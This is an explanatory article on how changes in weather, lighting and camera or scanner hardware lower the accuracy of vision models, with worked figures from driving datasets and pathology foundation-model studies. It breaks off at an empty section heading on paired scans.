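# Environmental distribution shift in computer vision and the limits of data augmentation

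## What is environmental distribution shift?

Environmental distribution shift is a difference in weather, lighting, or imaging hardware between a vision model's training images and the images it processes in use. A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label, a set of boxes around objects, or a class for every pixel. Developers train it on example images labeled with the correct answers. When new images look different from the examples, the model often becomes less accurate, even if the images show the same kinds of objects.

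A car detector trained on photographs of sunny streets may later be used in rain, where wet asphalt reflects headlights and raindrops blur the view. Similarly, a tumour classifier trained on microscope slides from one hospital may be used at a second hospital that has different staining chemistry and a different slide scanner. In both cases, the pixels differ from those in the training images, although the definition of a car or a tumour is the same.

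Let x be an image and y its correct label. The training distribution describes how often each combination of x and y occurs in the data that developers fit the model to, and the deployment distribution describes the same thing for the images the model processes in use. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if there is no limit on how the two can differ, learning from the training set is "arguably pointless", because accuracy in use can be arbitrarily bad. Any useful approach therefore has to assume that something stays fixed. Castro et al. also note that images in real use arrive without correct labels, so a hospital may have no easy way to see that accuracy has dropped.

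### Covariate shift

The usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of images, p(x), changes but the probability of each label given the image, p(y | x), stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a training set of cat and dog photographs and a test set of cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but "cat" is still the right label for a cartoon cat. Likewise, rain makes dark, streaky, low-contrast images common, but the right label for a car in these images is still "car".

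In principle, this kind of shift need not do harm. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) restates an older statistical result that, given enough training data, a correctly specified model (one that can represent the true relation between input and label) will make the best possible predictions without correction. A model too rigid to represent that relation may fit well only in some regions of the input space. Reweighting then helps by giving each training image a weight of p_deploy(x) / p_train(x), so that the images most typical of deployment count for more.

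Reweighting depends on having "enough training data" from the relevant conditions. A developer with a few hundred rainy photographs can give them more weight, but a developer with none has nothing to reweight, and the denominator of that ratio is zero. Adding a million photographs of sunny streets doesn't help much. Castro and colleagues write that learning under covariate shift makes sense only if the variation in the training data covers the conditions the model will encounter, and that beyond those there are "no guarantees about extrapolation performance".

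### Where the definition fails

Darkness is the clearest case in which p(y | x) changes, because it can remove the evidence for the label. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, drove the same routes through Zurich by day, at twilight and at night. Annotators then examined 151 of the night photographs in two passes. They first marked the regions they could label with certainty from the night image alone, then used a daytime photograph of the same spot to help label the rest. Of the 272.2 million pixels they labelled, 56.7 million, about a fifth, were in regions they could not label with certainty from the night image alone.

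That fraction comes from one consumer camera in one city, and a more sensitive sensor would presumably shrink it. Careless annotation doesn't seem to explain it, since when different people annotated 20 of the images again, their judgments of what was readable matched the first set on 95% of the pixels. Fog, rain and snow can also make parts of a street unreadable to a person, so *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) applied much the same two-pass procedure to 4,006 photographs of fog, night, rain and snow.

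A near-black patch illustrates how this changes p(y | x). In a daytime photograph, the patch is probably a shaded doorway or a dark car. At night, it could just as well be sky, road or a building, so the same pixels have different label probabilities. Human labellers also find such regions difficult. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 densely labelled night images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and found severe errors in roughly 70% of them, often with sky marked as building.

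Castro and colleagues offer a way to think about this. They add a third variable, z, for the physical reality in front of the device (in their case the patient's anatomy), and treat the image as an imperfect measurement of it. If the label depends only on the scene, then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x), where p(z | x) is proportional to p(x | z) p(z).

Fog, a street lamp or a new camera changes p(x | z), the way a scene z becomes an image x. In general, that also changes p(z | x), and with it p(y | x), the distribution of labels given an image. But p(y | x) stays the same if each image still determines its label, and the label is the same under both conditions. Drizzle and dusk mostly meet this requirement, so covariate shift is a workable approximation for them, but not for a moonless street. Stains on a microscope slide can fail it less visibly, because a shade of purple that marks a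 dense nucleus in one laboratory may be unremarkable in another that stains more heavily.

Researchers use the term "covariate shift" differently. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, classify changes of scanner and stain as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues use the term for changes in the population and call a change of scanner or protocol "acquisition shift". Their distinction is more careful, but the looser usage is common and does little harm if one keeps the black patch in mind.

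The tumour classifier faces a different difficulty because a new hospital also has different patients. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model whose developers used a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and mostly older patients. Clinics then want to use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and patients of other ages. This changes the image quality, the size and appearance of the brains, and the frequency of each tumour type. The skin-disease data in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) also differ in both equipment and population. The training images came from consumer-grade cameras in clinics in the United States, and the test images came from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. If accuracy is lower on the test images than on the training images, the comparison alone cannot show whether the camera or the population caused the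 drop.

Some of these differences have their own names. Label shift means that the frequency of each disease, p(y), changes while each disease looks the same as before. This shift can be drastic. Jahanifar and colleagues give the example of a detector for dividing cells that is trained on image tiles full of them and then performs poorly on normal whole slides, where they are rare. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends correcting for label shift by reweighting or recalibrating the model's class frequencies. Conditional shift means that the appearance of a disease, p(x | y), changes because of the patients or the device. Concept shift means that the rule connecting image and label changes, for instance because doctors have revised a diagnostic criterion. Training on images with altered colours does not prepare a model for concept shift.

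To isolate the effect of hardware, researchers have to keep everything else constant. *SCORPION* (2025) does this with 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, which gives 2,400 aligned images that differ only in the scanner used. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison and reports that even the outputs of foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks) vary with the scanner, so differences between patients cannot fully explain the variation. Sakaridis and colleagues similarly recorded bad-weather driving scenes in Switzerland so that the streets would resemble those in Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset from central Europe. But they mounted the camera in front of the windshield in clear weather and at night, and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the weather shift in their data also includes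 the effect of filming through glass.

### From scene to file

An image file is the product of a chain of physical and digital steps, and it helps to know which step a given change affects. Light leaves a source, reflects off objects, passes through the air and a lens, and lands on a sensor, which turns it into an electrical signal. Software then turns the signal into a picture. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) draw this chain as a causal diagram in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. They assign weather and lighting to the environment, noise and lens distortion to the sensor, and steps such as JPEG compression to a final "rendering" stage.

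Weather mainly affects the air and the surfaces in a scene. Fog and falling snow scatter light on its way to the lens. Rain also scatters some light and makes the road shine, while snow on the ground hides the boundary between road and sidewalk. Drops on the lens or windshield are also weather effects, but they alter the light later, when it reaches the vehicle or camera.

At night, street lamps and headlights replace the sun and light the scene from other directions and in other colours. Cameras also adjust to the change in light, and *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park et al., 2024) describes the three settings involved. A higher ISO makes the image brighter but can add noise. A slower shutter lets in more light but blurs motion. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A night photograph is therefore usually noisier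 or blurrier than a day photograph, as well as darker.

A change of hardware can change the lens, the sensor and the software. In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) simulated several of these parts separately: the size of the pixels, the colour filters over them, the exposure control, the bit depth (how many brightness levels the sensor can record) and demosaicking, the step that fills in the colours each pixel did not measure. They did this partly because car detectors did not transfer perfectly from one camera's dataset to another's. In-camera processing evens out some of the differences between sensors. According to *ISP4ML* (2019), the statistics of raw images can differ drastically between sensors, and even between copies of the same sensor because of manufacturing variation, while finished colour images are more nearly standard. But processing cannot recover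 a street that left no trace on the sensor, because its results are, as Baek and colleagues put it, "fundamentally bounded" by the original electrical signal.

In pathology, the steps that shape an image begin earlier, in the laboratory, where technicians fix, slice and stain the tissue. They most often stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest pink. A scanner then digitises the slide. Jahanifar and colleagues list sample preparation, staining protocol and scanner among the causes of shift, and advise anyone working on a practical pathology problem to expect a shift.

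### Domains, corruptions and augmentation

A domain is a set of images that share a source or a condition, such as one hospital, one camera, or night-time. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a domain that was not in the training data. A corruption is a change to an image's low-level appearance, such as noise, blur, or fog, that leaves its content the same.

Drenkow and colleagues distinguish corruption from distribution shift. They treat snow in Florida as a rare draw from an unchanged distribution, whereas a street-sign classifier moved to another country, with different signs and another language, faces a true shift. This distinction is sound when the reference point is the world, but relative to the training set, which is what the model learned from, a Florida snowfall that appears in none of the training images is also a shift. Their framework also shows that average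 error, which developers usually use to score a model, can hide failures in rare conditions. A model can fail on nearly every snowy image and still score well if snow is rare enough.

All of this differs from an adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker deliberately alters an image so that the model will get it wrong.

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images while keeping their labels, so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. For example, an engineer adds noise to a photograph of a car or shifts its colours, and still labels the result a car. Castro and colleagues describe augmentation as random, controlled perturbation that yields more "plausible data points". Some alterations require changing the label too. If the engineer mirrors a street scene, the boxes around the cars must also be mirrored. Whoever chooses the alterations is assuming something about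 what will vary when the model is used.

### Degrees of predictability

How much augmentation can help depends on how well developers foresaw the shift. A predictable shift is one that developers identified before deployment and could simulate or sample in training. An unknown shift appears in neither the training images nor the augmentations applied to them. "Unknown" is relative to the training set, so even snow is an unknown shift for a model trained without real or simulated snow.

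Many shifts fall between these extremes. Fog is one of the easier ones to simulate because it fades a scene with distance according to a short physical equation. An engineer who knows how far away each object is can add fog to a clear photograph fairly convincingly.

Night is an equally easy condition to name, but it is much harder to simulate. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that it is the harder of the two problems, partly because artificial lamps cast such different patterns of light. They used a neural network to make daytime photographs look like night, but the results contained unrealistic artefacts, so they added real twilight photographs to the training data to compensate.

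As with night, simple digital edits do not fully reproduce the effects of camera settings. Baek and colleagues displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed them about 202,000 times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They report that the usual digital augmentations do not capture the resulting shifts, and that models became more robust when training also included the physically captured variations. Photographing a screen differs from photographing a lit object, so I would trust the experiment more about sensors than about lighting. Still, an engineer who darkens finished image files may wrongly believe that this covers photographs taken with too little light.

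Other changes are ones that nobody identified in advance, such as a scanner released after the model was finished or wildfire smoke that turns the noon light orange. Jahanifar and colleagues call collecting more varied data the obvious solution but concede that assembling every conceivable distribution is exceedingly hard, especially in medicine, where expert labels are expensive and privacy rules restrict access. A developer has no example images to reweight and no equation to apply for such a change, and may learn of it only when the model starts to make mistakes.

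## How much accuracy is lost when the weather or the time of day changes?

Object detectors trained only on clear daytime images lose roughly half of their score at night and usually lose much less in rain or snow. Estimates for fog range from no loss to more than half. Each figure depends on which objects the researchers counted and on what differed between the training and test images besides the weather or time of day.

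### Detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, whose annotators tagged images with the weather and time of day. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on 3,563 other clear daytime images from BDD100K and on ACDC's images of fog (490), rain (1,661), snow (496) and night (487). The scores cover cars, buses, trucks and people. Sakaridis and colleagues list only 1,000 labelled rain images in ACDC and withhold the labels of half of them. Mahin and colleagues do not explain where their extra rain images came from, so their rain results deserve less trust than the rest.

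A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. In this study, a box was correct if its class was right and its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Engineers choose a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. A low threshold finds more objects but lets through more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds for one class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over all classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

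| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Relative drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 62.9% |

The YOLO detectors, of which YOLOv8n is the smallest, predict all their boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part.

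Relative drop is the lost score as a share of the clear-weather score:

Drop = 100 × (mAP_clear − mAP_weather) / mAP_clear

Mahin and colleagues count any gain in accuracy as a drop of zero. By this measure, rain reduced the detectors' accuracy by 19% to 35%, snow by 16% to 24%, and fog by at most 3%.

DETR had the largest relative drop, 62.9%, but it was already by far the weakest detector in clear weather. Its mAP fell by 0.18 at night, about half as much as YOLO11m's, and YOLO11m still scored higher at night than DETR did on a clear day. All five detectors were trained with the same learning rate and the same 100 passes through the training data, which may have suited DETR badly. The study's "Weather Robustness Index" has a similar problem because it divides a detector's average ACDC score by its clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, although YOLO11m had a higher mAP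 in every condition.

### Differences between classes

At night, the detectors lost 22% to 34% of their score on cars, 35% to 49% on people, 73% to 91% on trucks and 77% to 88% on buses. In snow, they lost almost nothing on cars but 45% to 66% on buses. The training images contained 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, and the losses at night were larger for the classes with fewer examples. The number of examples explains the cars' stability at least as well as their size and distinctive structure, which is the explanation Mahin and colleagues give. Buses are bigger than cars, and the detectors lost much more of their score on them.

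The bus and truck figures also rest on very few vehicles. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Because mAP gives every class equal weight, those 79 vehicles determine half of the night score. With only cars and people averaged, YOLO11m's drop at night shrinks from 54% to 27%. All five detectors did badly on the buses and trucks, but they were tested on the same 79 vehicles, so their similar results add little evidence. The fog set has just 23 buses, too few to measure any detector's accuracy on buses precisely. All five scored higher on them than on buses in clear weather, probably because the sample is small and not because fog helps.

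### Confidence scores

A detector that is often wrong is less dangerous if its confidence scores reveal it. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well confidence matches accuracy. Researchers sort a detector's boxes into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence, conf(B_m), with the share of its boxes that are correct, acc(B_m). ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin, |B_m|, out of N boxes in total:

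ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

For example, if 100 boxes have a confidence of 0.8 and 60 of them are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

Mahin and colleagues found that the YOLO detectors' expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.03 in every condition and was slightly lower at night than on clear days. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

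The improvement in YOLO11m's ECE at night is only limited reassurance, because ECE covers the boxes a detector produces and leaves out the people it misses. The model found 55% of the labelled people on clear days and 36% at night. A large number of very low-confidence boxes, nearly all of them wrong, would also bring the average gap closer to zero.

### Separating weather from place and camera

Besides weather, BDD100K and ACDC differ in location and cameras. BDD100K shows American roads and ACDC shows Swiss ones. Because of its two-pass annotation, ACDC's labels also include objects that the annotators could not make out in the night image, so a detector can lose points for missing them.

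These differences can also hide a loss of accuracy. The clear BDD100K test images contain about 11 cars each, and the ACDC images four or five. Emptier streets are probably easier, since fewer cars are small or partly hidden behind others. This may be why fog appeared not to reduce accuracy.

A test on ACDC's own clear images would have removed much of this uncertainty. Sakaridis and colleagues drove every route again in clear daylight with the same camera, matched the frames using GPS readings, and later labelled 1,503 of the clear images. They also tested two detectors trained on Cityscapes, the clear-weather European dataset, on both the clear and the adverse images in ACDC. Faster R-CNN scored 0.259 on the clear images and 0.144 at night, a relative drop of 44%. FCOS, a single-pass detector, fell from 0.263 to 0.144, or 45%.

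The night scores can be compared most fairly with the clear-weather scores, because the camera filmed through the windshield in fog, rain and snow but not at night or in clear weather. The comparison is still imperfect, since the clear-weather score covers streets from all four sets of routes, not just the night routes. Both detectors scored higher in snow than in clear weather, more likely because the snow routes had easier streets than because snow made detection easier.

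Sakaridis and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss occurs without bad weather. They trained more detectors on ACDC images and measured how far the Cityscapes-trained ones fell behind them. For Faster R-CNN, the gap was 0.050 on clear images and 0.069 on adverse ones. For FCOS, it was 0.059 and 0.097. More than half of the gap was therefore present in clear daylight, when the datasets still differ in camera and other respects. The estimate is rough because the detectors trained on clear ACDC images had 800 examples, while those trained on adverse images had 1,600.

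Segmentation results on the ACDC dataset suggest that models do poorly at night both because they lack night training images and because darkness itself makes the task harder. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, and they are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The model DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0% mIoU on night images after training on the daytime images of Cityscapes, and 59.2% after training on ACDC's 400 night training images. Some of that gain comes from training on images from the same camera as the test images. Even models trained on all four of ACDC's adverse conditions did worst at night, so adding night images to the training data did not remove the whole deficit.

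### Changing one condition in a simulator

In a simulator, the weather can change while the camera and labelling rules stay the same. For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to generate 2.5 million labelled frames in eight locations, with separate settings for cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density. They trained a Faster R-CNN on clear daytime scenes, where it scored 0.469. It scored 0.413 in rain, 0.411 under an overcast sky, 0.373 at dawn or dusk, 0.210 in fog and 0.154 at night.

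The relative changes from clear daytime in the three comparisons are:

| Condition | BDD100K to ACDC, five detectors | Clear ACDC to adverse ACDC, two detectors | SHIFT simulator, one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 to −3% | −16%, −24% | −55% |
| Rain | −19 to −35% | −8%, −14% | −12% |
| Snow | −16 to −24% | +8%, +13% | not included |
| Night | −50 to −63% | −44%, −45% | −67% |

Night is the worst condition in every column. The results for fog differ partly because "fog" covers both thin mist and fog dense enough to hide a car 30 metres away. The effect also depends on the task. In the simulator, rain lowered segmentation mIoU from 83.6% to 54.6% and fog lowered it to 62.4%, but fog hurt detection much more than rain did.

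Sun and colleagues repeated some of the tests on real images from BDD100K and found similar trends and similar rankings of methods, but the sizes of the effects sometimes differed. The expected calibration error of a segmentation model using its ordinary confidence scores was 64% in simulated rain but only 8% in real rain, which was lower than in real clear weather. At night it was 65% in the simulator and 49% on real images. A simulator is therefore better for identifying which conditions cause problems than for predicting how much accuracy a real car will lose.

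### Missed objects at a fixed threshold

Because mAP covers all confidence thresholds, it does not show how many objects a car would miss at the threshold its engineers have chosen. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* using YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on everyday photographs, without retraining it. They used clear daytime images from BDD100K to set a threshold meant to keep the average share of missed objects within 20%. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at the same threshold. The day and night images came from the same dataset, so a change of dataset cannot explain the difference.

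Engineers can lower the threshold at night, but this produces many false boxes. When Taylor and colleagues set separate thresholds for night images, they brought misses back within 20%, but the detector produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. A car would be undriveable if it braked for even a small fraction of these.

They also tested DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25% of objects in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each condition kept misses to about 19% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. The work is still in progress. The guarantee behind each threshold assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set it, so a threshold set for ordinary fog carries no guarantee in much denser fog.

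### Several changes at once

Real conditions often change together, as when a driver leaves the countryside in daylight and reaches a city after dark. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies, networks that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, under such combinations. They varied the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of traffic (cars or animals), changing up to three at a time. They ran the tests in VISTA, a simulator that builds scenes from recordings of real drives and updates the view as the policy steers. In each episode, a policy had to avoid failure for 200 steps at 30 steps per second, or just under seven seconds.

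Averaged over the policies, moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night each reduced success by about 31%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. Rain may matter less here than in the detection studies because a policy can stay on the road without recognising every vehicle.

Success rates fell most with the first change in conditions. A vision transformer trained from scratch on rural roads, on dry summer days with cars, succeeded in 100% of episodes in those conditions. Its success rate fell to 63% with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three. A convolutional network fell to 41% with one change and stayed close to that with further changes. Policies using features from large pretrained models stayed above 80% throughout.

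The losses from single changes do not simply add up. If urban roads and darkness reduced success independently, a policy that kept 69% of its success after each would keep about 48% after both, a loss of 52%. The measured loss was 29%, slightly less than for either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores useful edges at night. But VISTA depends on recorded drives, so the urban night scenes may instead come from easier roads than the urban daytime ones. One policy built on a pretrained model completed 61% of dry daytime urban episodes, 85% at night and 81% in rain, and it seems unlikely that darkness and rain both make city driving easier.

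Performance fell much further when season and time of day changed together. It dropped by 81% from spring days to summer nights, which Mallak and Maalouf describe as more than additive. Night alone caused a 31% drop, so the combined effect is more than additive only if the change from spring to summer causes a drop of less than 50% by itself. Some seasonal changes caused much larger drops than that, such as 85% from autumn to spring. Some of the apparent effect of season may come from having too few examples, because Mallak and Maalouf trained one autumn policy on a single recorded drive and the main summer policies on 14.

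## How much accuracy is lost when the camera or scanner changes?

Changing the scanner may barely affect a medical model's accuracy, or it may raise the error rate from about 5% to nearly 50%. Some of the worst results come from models trained on a single device. Newer models often rank patients about equally well across scanners, but the diagnosis they give the same patient can still change with the scanner.

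### Early results from hospitals

In an influential early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Their networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

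AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

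About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH images. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network could easily learn to do this, because one that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time. The visual traces of the hospital are a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not predict it elsewhere.

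In the same year, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues described a system for eye scans in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. One network labels the tissues in a scan, and another uses that map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The system got 5.5% of recommendations wrong on the type of scanner that supplied the training data and 46.6% wrong on another manufacturer's scanner. The team then retrained only the tissue-labelling network, adding 152 scans from the new device, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. That test had only 116 patients, too few to show that the system became more accurate on the new scanner than on the old one. The result shows that a developer who knows which scanner will be used can reverse a very large loss of accuracy with a modest number of labelled scans.

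The loss also depends on the type of imaging. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports a loss in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners. On average, the losses were worst for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The paper suggests this is because image features depend on the scanner's settings to different degrees. CT brightness follows a standard physical scale and MRI brightness does not, which fits this explanation.

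### Holding out a whole hospital

In pathology, a common test of this kind is Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) adapted it for *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets with real distribution shifts. They cut 50 slides into about 450,000 patches, and a model has to decide whether the middle of each patch contains tumour. The model trains on patches from three hospitals and is tuned on patches from a fourth. The researchers kept the fifth hospital for the final test because its slides looked the most unusual.

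A standard network scored 93% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70% on patches from the fifth hospital, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of about 6 points across training runs that differed only in their random seed. Colour augmentation aimed at staining differences recovers much of the lost accuracy.

The 23-point gap probably overstates the effect of the new hospital. The patches behind the 93% came from the same slides as the training patches, so the network had already seen those patients' tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) measured this effect on nine prostate biopsy slides from one hospital. Seven models graded the tissue with a simple classifier. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, and 47% to 60% when the test slide was new. This drop occurred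 without any change of hospital, but its size may not carry over to Camelyon17, because nine slides is a tiny sample and grading prostate cancer is harder than spotting tumour.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Most new pathology systems start from a foundation model, which turns each image patch into a long list of numbers called features. A developer then trains a much smaller classifier on those features. Patches with similar features are called neighbours, and the classifier tends to treat them alike. Ideally, a tumour patch's neighbours would be other patches of the same tumour type, from any hospital.

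de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, checked this for ten models on about 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they looked at the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. The lowest score they discuss, for Phikon-v2, was 0.74. A simple classifier could also identify the centre from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

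When the classifier chose the wrong cancer type, it did so because some of the patch's neighbours had that type. De Jong and colleagues counted how many of these neighbours came from the same centre as the patch. By chance, one in five would. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. These neighbours had a different cancer from the patch, so they presumably came from other patients, and the model was not just recognising tissue from the same slide.

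PathoROB extends this approach to 20 foundation models. Its inventors, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, published it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, it covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index counts only the neighbours for which biology and hospital point in different directions:

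RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and OS is the number with another tissue class from the same hospital. Suppose the patch shows a tumour from hospital A. A tumour patch from hospital B adds one to SO, and a healthy patch from hospital A adds one to OS. A tumour patch from hospital A counts towards neither, because it would be a neighbour whether the model had learned biology or staining. An index of 1 means every counted neighbour shares the patch's tissue class but not its hospital, and 0.5 means SO and OS are equal.

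Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). BIFOLD reports that simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case it describes, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

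The index's average doesn't show how many patches contribute to it. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of PathoROB's Camelyon patches affect a model's score, depending on the model. The rest have no neighbours of either kind among the 11 that the index examines. Two models' scores may therefore describe different sets of patches.

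Grisi and colleagues instead search outward from every patch until they find several neighbours of each kind, and compare the distances. This ranks the models in nearly the same order as the index does, but it also shows how many patches are at risk. With Virchow2, 13% of the Camelyon patches were at least as close to the wrong tissue from the same hospital as to the right tissue from another hospital, compared with 99% with Hibou-L. Yet simple classifiers could tell tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy using any of the 20 models, including Hibou-L, so a developer who tested only on familiar hospitals would have little reason to suspect a problem.

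How much harm these signatures do depends on the classifier's training data. If every hospital contributes tumours and healthy tissue in the same proportions, the classifier gains little from recognising the hospital. Grisi and colleagues found smaller losses from shortcuts in models whose features gave biology more weight. But Ebbert and Della Corte found that HistoEncoder, the model whose features best identified individual slides, was also the most accurate on new slides. Evidently, a model's features can contain a lot of irrelevant information and still capture biology better than those of other models.

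### The same slide on several scanners

A change of hospital also changes the patients and the staining, so these scores don't isolate the scanner's effect. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) came closer to isolating it, using 200 breast tumours and four scanners. It tested how well detectors found dividing cells, measured by F1, which combines the share of these cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The detectors averaged 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 on images from another scanner, a loss of more than half.

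Adding the missing scanner to the training data does not always fix this. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), training a tumour-segmentation network on several scanners did not completely close the gap between them. All the models did worst on the same scanner, even though its images were in their training data. Some scanners may produce images in which tumours are harder to outline, much as streets are harder to segment in the dark even for models trained on night images.

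*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of how the scanner alone affects current foundation models. The team took 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient, from a Stockholm hospital and scanned each slide on five devices. Two were the same Hamamatsu model, which served as a check. The team then tested 13 pathology foundation models and one network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers on slides from a large public collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three biomarkers (ER, PR and HER2) that guide treatment.

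AUC stayed largely stable across the scanners, although most models graded tumours somewhat less well on images from the one scanner limited to 20× magnification. But for most pairs of scanners, the models gave the same slides systematically higher probabilities on one device than on the other. The probabilities from the two Hamamatsu scanners agreed almost perfectly.

AUC can't show whether the predicted probabilities have shifted, because it depends only on how they rank the patients. If a new scanner raises every probability by 0.10, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But a patient at 0.45 moves to 0.55, and a clinic that treats everything above 0.5 as positive will change the diagnosis. Thiringer and colleagues compared the scanners with each other, not with the patients' true outcomes. Even so, if the same patients get different average probabilities on two scanners, the model must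 be miscalibrated on at least one of them.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much the diagnoses from different scanners agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 when every patient gets the same diagnosis from every scanner and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The values ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

Only 8.8% of the Stockholm patients were HER2-positive. If a classifier labeled that share positive on each of two scanners, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that about 90% of patients got the same label on both, usually negative. But fewer than half of the patients labeled positive on one scanner would also be labeled positive on the other.

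Thiringer and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not consistently more stable, and that H0-mini, a small model designed for robustness, often did better than the large model its developers derived it from. This doesn't really contradict PathoROB's correlation with training data, since PathoROB compares hospitals and not just scanners. In both studies, models trained on images paired with text did well. In the Stockholm study, though, the most stable models were not the best at the diagnostic tasks, so a buyer may have to give up some accuracy to get consistency.

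*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. It reports more encouraging robustness for several foundation models, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Both findings can be true. Accuracy stays the same if a change of scanner corrects as many diagnoses as it makes wrong, but all of those patients still receive a different diagnosis.

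### Training on paired scans

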